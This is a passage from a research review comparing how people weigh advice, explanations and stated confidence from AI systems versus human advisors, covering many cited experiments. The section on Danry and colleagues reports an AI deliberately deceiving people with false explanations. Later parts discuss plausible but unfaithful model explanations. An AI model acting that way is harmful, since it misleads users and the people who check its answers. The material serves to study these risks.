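Their questions were also better suited to explanations. For example, an advisor might explain that a pitch covers about 7,000 square metres, so 83 million people with one square metre each would need about 12,000 pitches. A student who thinks four people fit into a square metre can divide by four and get 3,000. She could do much less with a stranger's vague memory of a history lesson.

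The contrast between the two studies is therefore weak evidence that people treat a machine's reasons differently from a person's. The higher average weight could also mean either that the students gave more weight to every answer that came with a calculation or that they did so only when the calculation was sound.

### The same reasons under two labels

To compare reasons given by an AI with reasons given by a person, an experiment has to vary the advisor and the reasons separately. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) did this with 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley. Together they answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions from academic tests in 25 subjects, including physics, sociology and philosophy. For each question, a student estimated the probability that each of the four options was correct, saw the advisor's answer and then estimated the probabilities again.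 Some students believed the advisor was an "AI chatbot" and others believed it was an "expert". Some saw only the answer, while others also saw written reasons.

The weight of advice here is how far a student moves toward certainty in the advisor's option, as a share of the distance they could have moved. A student who gives that option a 40% chance before the advice and a 55% chance after it has moved 15 of a possible 60 points, so the weight is 0.25. The table shows the average weights implied by Zhang's main regression.

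| Advisor's label | Answer only | Answer and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Expert | 0.30 | 0.33 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Reasons increased the weight people gave the chatbot's advice by 0.06 and the expert's by 0.03, and the difference between those effects has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people respond differently to a machine's reasons, but it could easily have missed a difference of 0.11, the gap between high-quality and neutral advisors in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis.

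A bigger limitation is that a language model, GPT-3.5, wrote all the advice, including the advice attributed to the expert. Zhang therefore tested how people treat identical reasons under two labels, much as Önkal and colleagues did with the analyst and the taxi driver. The experiment can't show whether human-written reasons differ from machine-written ones, or whether readers respond to any difference.

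Zhang's study gives some evidence on whether reasons help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In most of the main analyses, students gave correct advice hardly any more weight than incorrect advice. In a further analysis that accounted for their initial confidence, students who received reasons did distinguish between the two. Zhang had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. The finding is still plausible, because academic questions often have an argument that a student can follow, and these students learned the correct answer after each question, which gave them practice at judging the advisor.

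### Correct and incorrect advice counted separately

In an early study of AI explanations, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues list this among several experiments in which explanations increased acceptance without helping people tell right advice from wrong.

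Mishra and colleagues' own experiment used a much newer model, GPT-5.1. They showed 240 people in Germany and Austria 16 used-car advertisements each, with photographs, technical details and an asking price. Participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none worked in the trade. They judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. All of them saw the model's verdict on each car, and half also read its explanation. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the model was correct on 75% of them.

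Half the participants in each of these groups also saw two more verdicts from the same model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. The next table shows how often participants followed the model's overall verdict. They gave no answer before seeing the advice, so these figures include cases in which they would have reached the same verdict without it.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed incorrect advice | Discrimination |
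|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 9.9 points |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 points |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 11.7 points |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 64.2% | 10.5 points |

Explanations clearly increased how often people followed correct advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations made people accept more correct advice only. A clear change in one case and an unclear change in the other don't show that the two changes differ, and when the researchers compared them directly, they found no difference. Participants also saw three times as many correct verdicts as incorrect ones, so the figures for incorrect advice are less precise. The effect of explanations on how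 often people followed incorrect advice could have been anywhere from a decrease of about 4 points to an increase of about 9.

Explanations made people's final decisions about 3 percentage points more accurate, but this doesn't show that people got better at judging the advice. Explanations led people to follow correct advice 4.7 points more often. If they had increased the following of incorrect advice by the same amount, accuracy would still have risen by 2.4 points, because the model was right three times out of four.

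The separate verdicts more clearly made people accept advice whether it was correct or incorrect, and both increases were statistically significant. The effect came entirely from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, the rate of following correct advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the rate of following incorrect advice rose from 62.5% to 75.0%.

People evidently took the agreement as confirmation. The researchers had arranged for the model to be right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, so in this experiment agreement was no evidence that it was right. Participants couldn't know that, and outside the laboratory agreement is often a good sign. It is a weaker sign when both opinions come from one model, which may make the same mistake twice. When the verdicts disagreed, people behaved as if they hadn't seen them, although the disagreement might have served as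 a warning.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found that people respond similarly when several AI advisors agree. Their 348 participants made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and each advisor gave its reasons in ordinary language. Strong agreement among the advisors led to overreliance (following AI advice when it is wrong). A single dissenting advisor reduced the pressure to conform.

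Other experiments differ on whether explanations increase reliance on correct advice only. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment by Schemmer and others in which people saw which features had mattered most to the AI's prediction. They accepted more correct advice and overrode incorrect advice as often as before, which is the pattern that Graeber and colleagues found with human speakers. *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, by Reinhard, Li and colleagues, summarizes a study in which Kim and others (2025) tested a language model's answers with 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on all its answers. Khanna and colleagues found the same pattern with a medical AI. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

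### Willingness to accept advice and ability to judge it

Signal detection theory separates how readily people accept advice from how well they judge it. Researchers use it when someone has to tell a signal from noise, such as a tumour from a harmless shadow on a scan. A doctor who calls every scan suspicious will find every tumour, even if they can't tell tumours from shadows. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to people who disagree with an AI and have to decide whether to adopt its answer, with correct advice as the signal and incorrect advice as the noise.

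The theory describes each person by two numbers:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of incorrect advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of correct advice accepted) + z(share of incorrect advice accepted)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, d′, measures how well someone tells correct advice from incorrect advice, and it is 0 for a person who accepts both equally often. The second, c, measures reluctance to accept advice, and it is positive for someone who tends to reject advice and negative for someone who tends to accept it.

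Berger and colleagues analysed ten existing data sets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong.

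These rates give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so people were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and were also reluctant to take it. The AI was right and the person wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse was true in about 13. People therefore rejected about 14 correct answers for every 3 wrong ones they adopted.

The next table uses these figures to show what an explanation could achieve by changing one of the two numbers. The last column gives the number of correct final answers in those 34 disagreements.

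| When the AI and the person disagree | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Correct answers out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as they were | 34% | 20% | 17.5 |
| Equally good judges without the reluctance (c = 0) | 58% | 42% | 19.9 |
| Equally reluctant judges with twice the d′ | 42% | 15% | 20.0 |
| People who always follow the AI | 100% | 100% | 21.0 |

An explanation that only made people less reluctant to take advice would help them as much as one that made them twice as good at judging it. People judged the advice so poorly that they would have done better to follow the AI every time (last row), though this holds only as long as the AI is more accurate than they are.

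In four of the ten data sets, some people also received explanations, across 16 experimental conditions and 50,390 decisions. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in how explanations affected d′ or c, though one might expect a higher d′ or a lower c. Among expert dermatologists, for example, explained advice led to no better diagnoses than unexplained advice.

This large body of evidence provides little information about written reasons. Seven of the 16 conditions come from one study, in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Its explanations were highlighted words, coloured heat maps or example reviews. One of the heat maps was random, and in another condition people saw the AI's accuracy rate instead of an explanation.

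Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI answer separately, so that nobody has to judge the AI's advice. If they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten data sets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 points on average. It was also more accurate than giving people advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 conditions, about equal in two and worse in three. All three involved the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a second person was barely better than chance. The procedure also takes more work, because it needed the second person in between a fifth and a half of all cases.

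### When both answers come with good reasons

The experiments on human advisors suggest why an AI's reasons might be less helpful than a person's. In the financial experiment, listeners benefited from preferring richer explanations because speakers who were wrong tended to have less to say.

A language model can give a detailed and orderly defence of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one, and detail is then no longer a valid cue that the answer is right. Suppose human advisors give detailed reasons for 70% of their correct answers and 40% of their wrong ones. Detail is then 1.75 times as common among correct answers, so by Bayes' rule, a listener who thinks an advisor has a 75% chance of being right should raise that to 84% on hearing a detailed explanation. If a model gives detailed reasons for 95% of its answers, whether right or wrong, the detail is not evidence that the answer is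 right, and she should stay at 75%. If she instead responds to the model as she would to a person, she will raise her estimate to 84% for every detailed answer, including the wrong ones.

The argument assumes that models explain their mistakes as fully as their correct answers and that people don't adjust to this. Researchers could test the first assumption by scoring a model's explanations for richness, as Graeber and colleagues did with their speakers' explanations.

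Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested the worst case, in which an AI deceives people. Their 589 participants each read 20 true or false statements, either trivia or news headlines, and rated how true each one seemed from 1 to 5. They then got feedback from an AI and could change their ratings. Some participants got only a label calling the statement true or false, while others got an explanation. Some of the feedback was honest and the rest was deceptive, with explanations of why a true statement was false or a false one true.

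Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than deceptive labels did. They also changed people's minds more than honest explanations did. Neither trust in AI nor a tendency to question one's first impressions reliably affected how well people resisted the deceptive explanations.

The comparison with labels is more informative, because the AI misled both groups but gave reasons to only one. The comparison with honest explanations is harder to interpret. Someone who first rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. If participants' first ratings were mostly on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations could shift them further even if the reasons were no more convincing.

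Danry and colleagues imagine someone asking an AI about a headline that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis. The AI replies that production involves lyophilization and chromatography, which give off greenhouse gases. Vaccine production does use both processes, but there is no evidence that they contribute meaningfully to climate change. Few readers could check the AI's explanation, and Cruz and Lombrozo found that technical terms make even an empty explanation more satisfying.

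These explanations were designed to mislead. A model's explanations for its unintended errors may be less persuasive. The wrong verdicts in the used-car experiment were unintended errors, and explanations had no clear effect on how often people followed them. The evidence that AI explanations can mislead is therefore stronger for deliberate deception than for unintended errors.

### Conversation, fluency and the model's real reasons

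*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a different way of making explanations more persuasive. (XAI means explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making AI decisions understandable.) The 306 participants decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Some could look up explanations on a dashboard, such as a chart of the factors that counted most or the smallest change that would have reversed the prediction. Others could get the same kinds of information by chatting with the system. In one version of the chat, language models wrote the replies.

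People in both groups relied too much on the AI, and the replies written by language models made this worse. These replies used the same explanation methods as the dashboard, so the difference probably came from how the information sounded. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. In their study, people who felt they understood the system and trusted it also tended to rely on it more.

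A conversation may also feel more like advice from a person, but that seems to matter less. In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three AI advisors a more human manner and changed the tone of their explanations. Participants found the advisors more useful in some tasks, but on average were no more inclined to conform. So fluent reasons may persuade people even when they don't mistake the program for a person.

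A machine's reasons can also mislead by being plausible without being faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of a gap in the applicant's records, but its explanation cites a low income. A bank clerk who checks the income will find that it is low and approve the rejection, without knowing that it was based on the gap. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the gap, so she could have questioned it.

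Human advisors may also give unfaithful reasons, constructed after they have decided what to advise. But if a person's reasons are poor because she knows little, a listener may still notice. An unfaithful AI explanation may show no sign of what went wrong.

Even a faithful explanation of how a model reached its prediction can make people less likely to notice its large errors, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others found in an experiment cited by Mishra and colleagues. People may have looked at the model's reasoning instead of the case. The explanations in the used-car experiment also told participants how the model had reached its verdict, but gave them no new evidence about the car.

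### Clues that still help

A fluent explanation can still show signs that the answer is wrong. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, people found explanations less credible when the reasons didn't support the conclusion. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can spot both faults without knowing the subject, but checking for them won't reveal a false premise if the rest of the explanation is consistent with it.

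Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave its sources. A source gives readers something to check outside the explanation, so the two may affect people quite differently. A fact-checking study in Sun's thesis examines the role of each when people check a model's verdict on a claim.

Fok and Weld (2024), whom Mishra and colleagues cite, argue more generally that explanations help when they let people verify an answer, and that most don't. In the experiments on human advisors, arguments likewise worked best on problems that people could solve again for themselves.

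Reinhard and colleagues asked 13 IT support agents and managers to assess ChatGPT's answers to technical questions. The staff tried the steps it suggested and found several errors, for example where the right steps depended on whether a customer was using a browser or an app. They could find these errors because they knew the systems. A customer could also try the steps, but might not know why they had failed.

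Another approach is to make people think before they rely on the explanation. Danry and colleagues describe experiments on food choices in which people had limited access to an AI's recommendations and had to work out more of the answer themselves. Participants considered the explanations more carefully and accepted fewer wrong recommendations. They also found the task more demanding, which might discourage people from using such a system if they have a choice.

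## Do people read an AI's confidence as they read a person's?

An AI system can state its confidence outright, for example as "70% sure", or suggest it through wording, as when a chatbot writes "probably" or leaves the word out. When the output gives no sign of confidence, people still form an impression of how sure the system is. Researchers have directly compared such impressions of humans and machines. The main experiments on stated confidence tested only an AI, so comparisons with human advisors on that point rely on separate studies.

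### Confidence attributed to a silent machine

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments in which people watched others make choices and judged how confident those others were. In most of the experiments, the task was to spot which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. Participants did the task themselves and then watched choices by "another person" and by a robot or a computer algorithm. The same procedure generated both agents' choices and response times, so the two were equally accurate and equally fast. Neither agent gave any indication of its confidence.

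The table shows the average confidence that participants attributed to each agent, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the five experiments that compared these ratings for machines and people.

| Task | Machine | Participants | Confidence of the machine | Confidence of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a pattern, with human-like response times | Robot | 113 | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Spotting a pattern, with fast and regular response times | Robot | 109 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
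| The same, without pictures of the agents | Algorithm | 56 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Saying which country has more or fewer people | Algorithm | 59 | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | Algorithm | 60 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

In the first four experiments, participants thought the machine was more confident than the person, although both behaved identically. The gap narrowed as participants watched more choices, but it didn't disappear.

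Participants were otherwise quite good at reading confidence. They rated an agent as more confident when it answered quickly and, if it was right, when the trial was easier. But in the first two experiments, difficulty affected their ratings of the robot only about half as much as their ratings of the person. So people expected the robot to be more confident in general and to lose less confidence on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful.

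For emotions, there was no overall difference in how confident the person and the machine seemed, but participants thought whichever they watched second was about 4 points more confident. Some participants said the other people's choices had surprised them. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing these apparent mistakes improved their opinion of the machine.

Their main explanation is that people start with beliefs about who is good at a task. To test this, they showed 57 participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made the algorithms equally accurate and asked how confident each one seemed. Participants rated the formerly better algorithm's confidence at 58.9 and the other's at 55.1.

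Beliefs about accuracy therefore affect attributed confidence, but they may not explain the whole gap between machines and people. A 25-point difference in accuracy produced a gap in attributed confidence of less than 4 points, while the labels "robot" and "person" produced gaps of 9 to 12 points in the same kind of task. Colombatto and Fleming think people probably both believe that machines are far better than humans at spotting patterns and assume that machines don't have doubts.

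People inferred confidence from presumed accuracy, which is the reverse of the confidence heuristic. Colombatto and Fleming warn that the two inferences could reinforce each other. People who presume a machine is accurate may infer that it is confident, then treat that confidence as a further sign of accuracy, without having learned anything new about the machine.

One of the seven experiments tested whether people also take more advice from an algorithm than from a person. The 52 participants chose a patch, saw another person's or an algorithm's choice and could then change their own. When the advice contradicted them, they switched 29.5% of the time, and more often for the algorithm than for the person. The size of this difference is uncertain because the article's averages for the two advisors convert to switching rates of 87% and 61%, which don't fit an overall rate of 29.5%.

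The task had only two options, so advice that contradicted a participant was correct whenever her first answer was wrong. Participants switched more often in those cases, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Colombatto and Fleming don't report whether participants did this better or worse with the algorithm, so its extra influence may have applied to its good and bad advice alike. Participants in this experiment also didn't rate the advisors' confidence, so they may have followed the algorithm because it seemed surer or because they thought it was better at the task.

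### When the AI states its confidence

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw an AI's answer and could then revise their own. Each AI answer came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half the puzzles, compared with 26% for people in a pilot study.

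The next table shows how often people ended up with a wrong answer compared with a right one. A ratio above 1 means wrong final answers were more common.

| AI's stated confidence | Person right at first, AI wrong | Person wrong at first, AI right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High confidence made people more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. But most people who had the right answer kept it when the AI gave a wrong one with high confidence, and most people who had the wrong answer kept it when the AI gave the right one with low confidence. Since people usually started with a wrong answer, they probably made more mistakes by ignoring correct advice given with low confidence than by following wrong advice given with high confidence.

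Fregosi and colleagues call an AI's answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated otherwise. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the answer was calibrated and by 2 points when it was miscalibrated. They suggest that people may have sensed when the AI's confidence didn't fit its answer.

A simpler explanation is that people followed the labels. If they accept confident answers and reject hesitant ones, they will do well when the confident answers are right and the hesitant ones are wrong, even if they can't sense whether the confidence is justified. Calibration in the usual sense also describes many answers rather than a single one. A perfectly calibrated advisor who says "90%" will still be wrong one time in ten.

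Each combination of confidence and correctness also used different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles themselves. The contrast between high and low confidence is probably too large for the puzzles to explain all of it.

People therefore seem to respond to an AI's confidence much as they do to a person's. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people who got no feedback gave more weight to confident human advisors, and in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment they gave more weight to a confident AI. But Fregosi and colleagues didn't include a human advisor, and the two experiments used different tasks and measures, so we can't tell from them whether the effect is equally strong.

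Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli and others (2022), who found that people sometimes made better decisions when an AI seemed more confident than it should have been. This makes sense if people are too reluctant to take advice from an AI that is better than they are, as they were in the data sets Berger and colleagues analysed. The same exaggeration will do harm if the AI is less accurate than its users.

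### Can people correct for an AI that is too sure?

People who use the same system repeatedly might learn to discount its claims. Li and Steyvers tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust* (2026). In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a brief animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and the AI's stated confidence. They then said whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

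The AI was right half the time in every group, but the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy. One group saw confidence figures that were mostly above 50% for right answers and mostly below 50% for wrong ones. For two other groups, the researchers shifted all the figures up or down. For the last group, they reversed the figures, so a high one meant the AI was probably wrong. The table shows how often participants correctly judged whether the AI was right.

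| AI's stated confidence | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Centred | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants with the overconfident AI accepted 92% of its correct answers and 19% of its incorrect ones, a gap of 73 points. The gap was 72 points for those with the centred AI. Participants whose AI had reversed confidence had much more difficulty. Their gap rose from −17 points to 38, and 44% of them never got much better than chance, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

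Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b measures a participant's general trust in the AI, and w measures how strongly she responds to its confidence. Someone who takes every statement at face value has a b of 0 and a w of 1. At the start, the average participant had a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69, so she took a stated confidence of 50% to mean 65% and one of 90% to mean 89%. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so she took 50% to mean 13% and 90% to mean 99%.

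People were right to trust "90%" more after meeting an overconfident AI, because the researchers had set that AI to be nearly always right when it stated 90% and nearly always wrong when it stated 60%. Participants only had to learn the threshold above which to trust it. Errors are much harder to spot when an AI states 90% for both its right and its wrong answers, because no threshold separates them. The experiment therefore shows that people can correct for confidence that is uniformly too high, but not that they can find the errors of an AI whose confidence contains little information.

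Sah and colleagues found that confident errors lowered human advisors' credibility ratings. People's general trust in the overconfident AI also changed faster after wrong answers than after right ones, but their trust in the underconfident AI changed faster after right answers. People learned most from whichever outcome showed that the AI's confidence was off, rather than simply being harsher about its mistakes.

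This comparison also rests on separate studies. Li and Steyvers did not include a human advisor, and they measured how people judged the AI, not whether they followed its advice on a question of their own. Their participants also learned the truth within seconds, whereas people who ask a chatbot for advice often don't.

### When the AI's confidence affects the person's own

An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people in the United States to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and stated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80%, so it was well calibrated overall. Participants were right 64% of the time.

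While people worked with the AI, their confidence moved 0.42 standard deviations closer to the AI's average confidence. Most of this shift remained when they worked alone again. In the second stage, they stated their confidence in each prediction before they saw the AI's answer, so they weren't just reacting to agreement on that question. The AI's role made no clear difference, and even people who only watched it decide moved towards its level of confidence.

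This made most participants more overconfident. Three-quarters of participants were already more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so as their confidence approached the AI's, it moved further from their own accuracy. An AI that reports its confidence honestly can therefore make people more overconfident when it is more accurate than they are.

This may also make people less willing to follow the AI. When the AI advised them, participants with poorly calibrated confidence rejected its correct advice more often. Li and colleagues suggest that people who had become too sure of themselves saw less reason to change their answers. But this is a correlation, and these participants may have rejected good advice for other reasons.

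Feedback weakened the effect. When participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right, their confidence in the last stage was no longer clearly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

The experiment had no group that made all 120 predictions without an AI, and the AI's average confidence was always the same, so the experiment can't show that an AI with 60% confidence would have made people less confident. Some participants who had been surer than the AI did become less sure, which the researchers take as evidence that the AI didn't just raise everyone's confidence. But extreme ratings tend to move towards the average even without an AI's influence.

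The idea for the study came from research on people who work together. Bang and others (2017) found that partners' average confidence became more similar when they made decisions jointly, regardless of how accurate each one was. Two people can both adjust their confidence, but this AI's confidence stayed the same and only the person's changed. Matching can help two people of similar ability because it puts their statements on the same scale, but it is less useful when one is right 80% of the time and the other 64%. Nobody in the income experiment worked with a human partner, so it remains unclear whether people copy a machine's confidence as readily as a person's.

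An AI may affect people's confidence without stating its own. In one study from *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) randomly assigned 300 people to plan events, such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, with or without advice from a language model. Those who received advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

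In an earlier study, 200 people could choose whether to see plans written by ChatGPT, each with an important step removed by the researchers. Those who used the advice were more confident and wrote more detailed plans of their own, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. Their confidence therefore wasn't a reliable sign that their plans were complete.

One experiment that did compare the two kinds of partner seems to point the other way. According to PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, people felt less sure of their decisions and changed their answers more often when they believed their partner was a machine rather than a human, although they performed equally well. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other findings, because help from an AI may make people more confident than no help, but still make them doubt themselves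 more than a human partner would, especially if they assume the machine is rarely unsure.

### Hedged wording from language models

Chatbots usually communicate in sentences, so they often have to express confidence in words. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) review how well those words reflect what a model can answer.

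Researchers can estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question many times and checking how often the answers agree, or by reading the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Users generally see neither figure. The probabilities tend to track accuracy better than the confidence a model expresses in words, so a model can answer firmly even when its probabilities are split between two answers.

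Steyvers and Peters distinguish calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An advisor who always says "70%" and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, so his confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to reject. In their example, GPT-3.5, now an old model, assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one 78% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini, after special training to state its confidence, the figure was 83% on trivia questions. Such training carries over only partly to other subjects.

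People's confidence and language models' confidence may be similarly informative. Cash and others (2025), whom Steyvers and Peters cite, gave people and models the same tasks and found that both were overconfident and that their confidence was about equally informative. However, the measure of informativeness also depends on how many questions each gets right, which the comparison didn't take into account. If the result holds, using a model's stated confidence as a guide would be as reasonable as using a person's. The risk is that users think the model is much more confident than it states.

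Models also interpret words such as "likely" roughly as people do. When researchers ask a model to turn such words into percentages, its answers are reasonably close to the average person's. But a model that interprets "likely" correctly can still use it for answers that are probably wrong.

People respect a human advisor less for saying "I'm not sure", but not for giving a range. The kind of hedge may matter as much for a chatbot. Most of the advice in Gaertig and Simmons's later experiments came from a statistical model, so people accept ranges from machines too.

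That doesn't settle whether saying "I'm not sure" hurts a chatbot's credibility as much as a person's. The phrase may make a person seem incompetent, but users may take it as a standard disclaimer when a chatbot says it, particularly if it appears with every answer. A warning that appears every time also can't help users tell which answers are wrong. In the study of event plans, people who used the advice failed to check it properly even though the screen that offered it displayed the notice "GenAI systems can make mistakes. Consider checking important information."

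### Voice and hesitation

In conversation, people also judge confidence from tone of voice, pauses and movement, which written text leaves out. The missing cues may matter less than one would expect. In Pulford and colleagues' study, pairs did about as well by instant message as face to face, and in the financial experiment, transcripts kept most of the effect of the recordings. But those messages and explanations came from people, whose choice of words and willingness to speak first partly reflected what they knew. A chatbot replies to every question, so the fact that it answers is little evidence that its answer is good.

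Text on a screen still keeps one cue from conversation, the time an answer takes. In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, people took a quick response as a sign of confidence, and speed affected their ratings of the robot about a quarter more than their ratings of the person. This rule is sensible for people, who usually take longer when they are unsure, but a chatbot's delay may depend on a busy server or a long reply. Colombatto and Fleming propose that systems detect when users are likely to infer high confidence, for example after a fast answer, and warn them if the answer is less reliable than it seems.

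## Does advice count for more or less because a machine gives it?

Researchers use "algorithm aversion" to mean preferring a person's judgment to a machine's even when the machine's is better. "Algorithm appreciation" is the opposite reaction, giving advice more weight because it seems to come from a machine. An algorithm here is any formula or program that turns information into an estimate, from a simple average to a chatbot. The experiments that made the two terms popular measured different things, although they are often cited as if they contradicted each other.

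### Choosing a forecaster after seeing its mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In three of them, participants predicted from application files how well real business students had done. In the other two, they ranked U.S. states by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus. The person's forecasts were the participant's own in four experiments and an earlier participant's in the fifth.

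In four of the experiments, some participants saw how the model had done on 10 or 15 practice cases before they chose, some saw how the person had done, and others saw both or neither. People's errors were larger than the model's in every experiment, by 15–29% in forecasts about students and by 90–97% in forecasts about airline passengers.

Even so, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Most of those who saw both sets of results had watched the model beat the person, and they too chose it less often than participants who had never seen it perform. (In one of the four experiments, this last difference could easily be chance.)

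Confidence in the model also fell more than confidence in the person. In the first experiment, participants who saw neither forecaster perform rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those who saw only the model's results. The matching figures for confidence in their own forecasts were 2.70 and 2.47. But people may be lenient with themselves. When the person was someone else, confidence fell by 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the person, and both declines were statistically significant.

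It can be reasonable to lose more confidence in a machine than in a person after the same mistake, if people expected more of the machine. Suppose a good algorithm is right 95% of the time, a good human forecaster is right 70% of the time, and a poor forecaster of either kind is right half the time. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts out 50% sure that each is good should be 9% sure about the algorithm after one error and 38% sure about the person. People in these experiments did worse when they chose the person while the model was still more accurate.

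The experiments show what happens after people see a machine make errors, but not that people dislike machine advice in general. Participants who hadn't seen any results tended to prefer the model or have no preference. The choice was all or nothing, so someone who refused to stake her bonus on the model might still have moved her own estimate towards it.

### The same number under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured the weight of advice instead. They labelled the advice as coming from "an algorithm" or from other people, and didn't tell participants how accurate the advisor had been. In the first four rows of the table, both groups got the same numbers. These were averages of earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute them either to people or to an algorithm that had averaged them.

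| Task | Participants | Weight, "algorithm" | Weight, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another on a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A stranger's weight, judged by students | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Another visual estimate, with the source described | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

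People gave more weight to the algorithm's advice every time. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

For the photograph, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so relying more on the advice made people more accurate. But everyone got nearly perfect advice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have resisted wrong advice from an algorithm.

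In the last row, participants knew that the algorithm combined estimates from 314 people, while the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. Logg and colleagues put the best weight at about 1 for the algorithm and 0.50 for the person. By that standard, participants gave the algorithm 0.66 too little weight and the person 0.26 too little. They underweighted the algorithm more even though they gave it more weight than the person.

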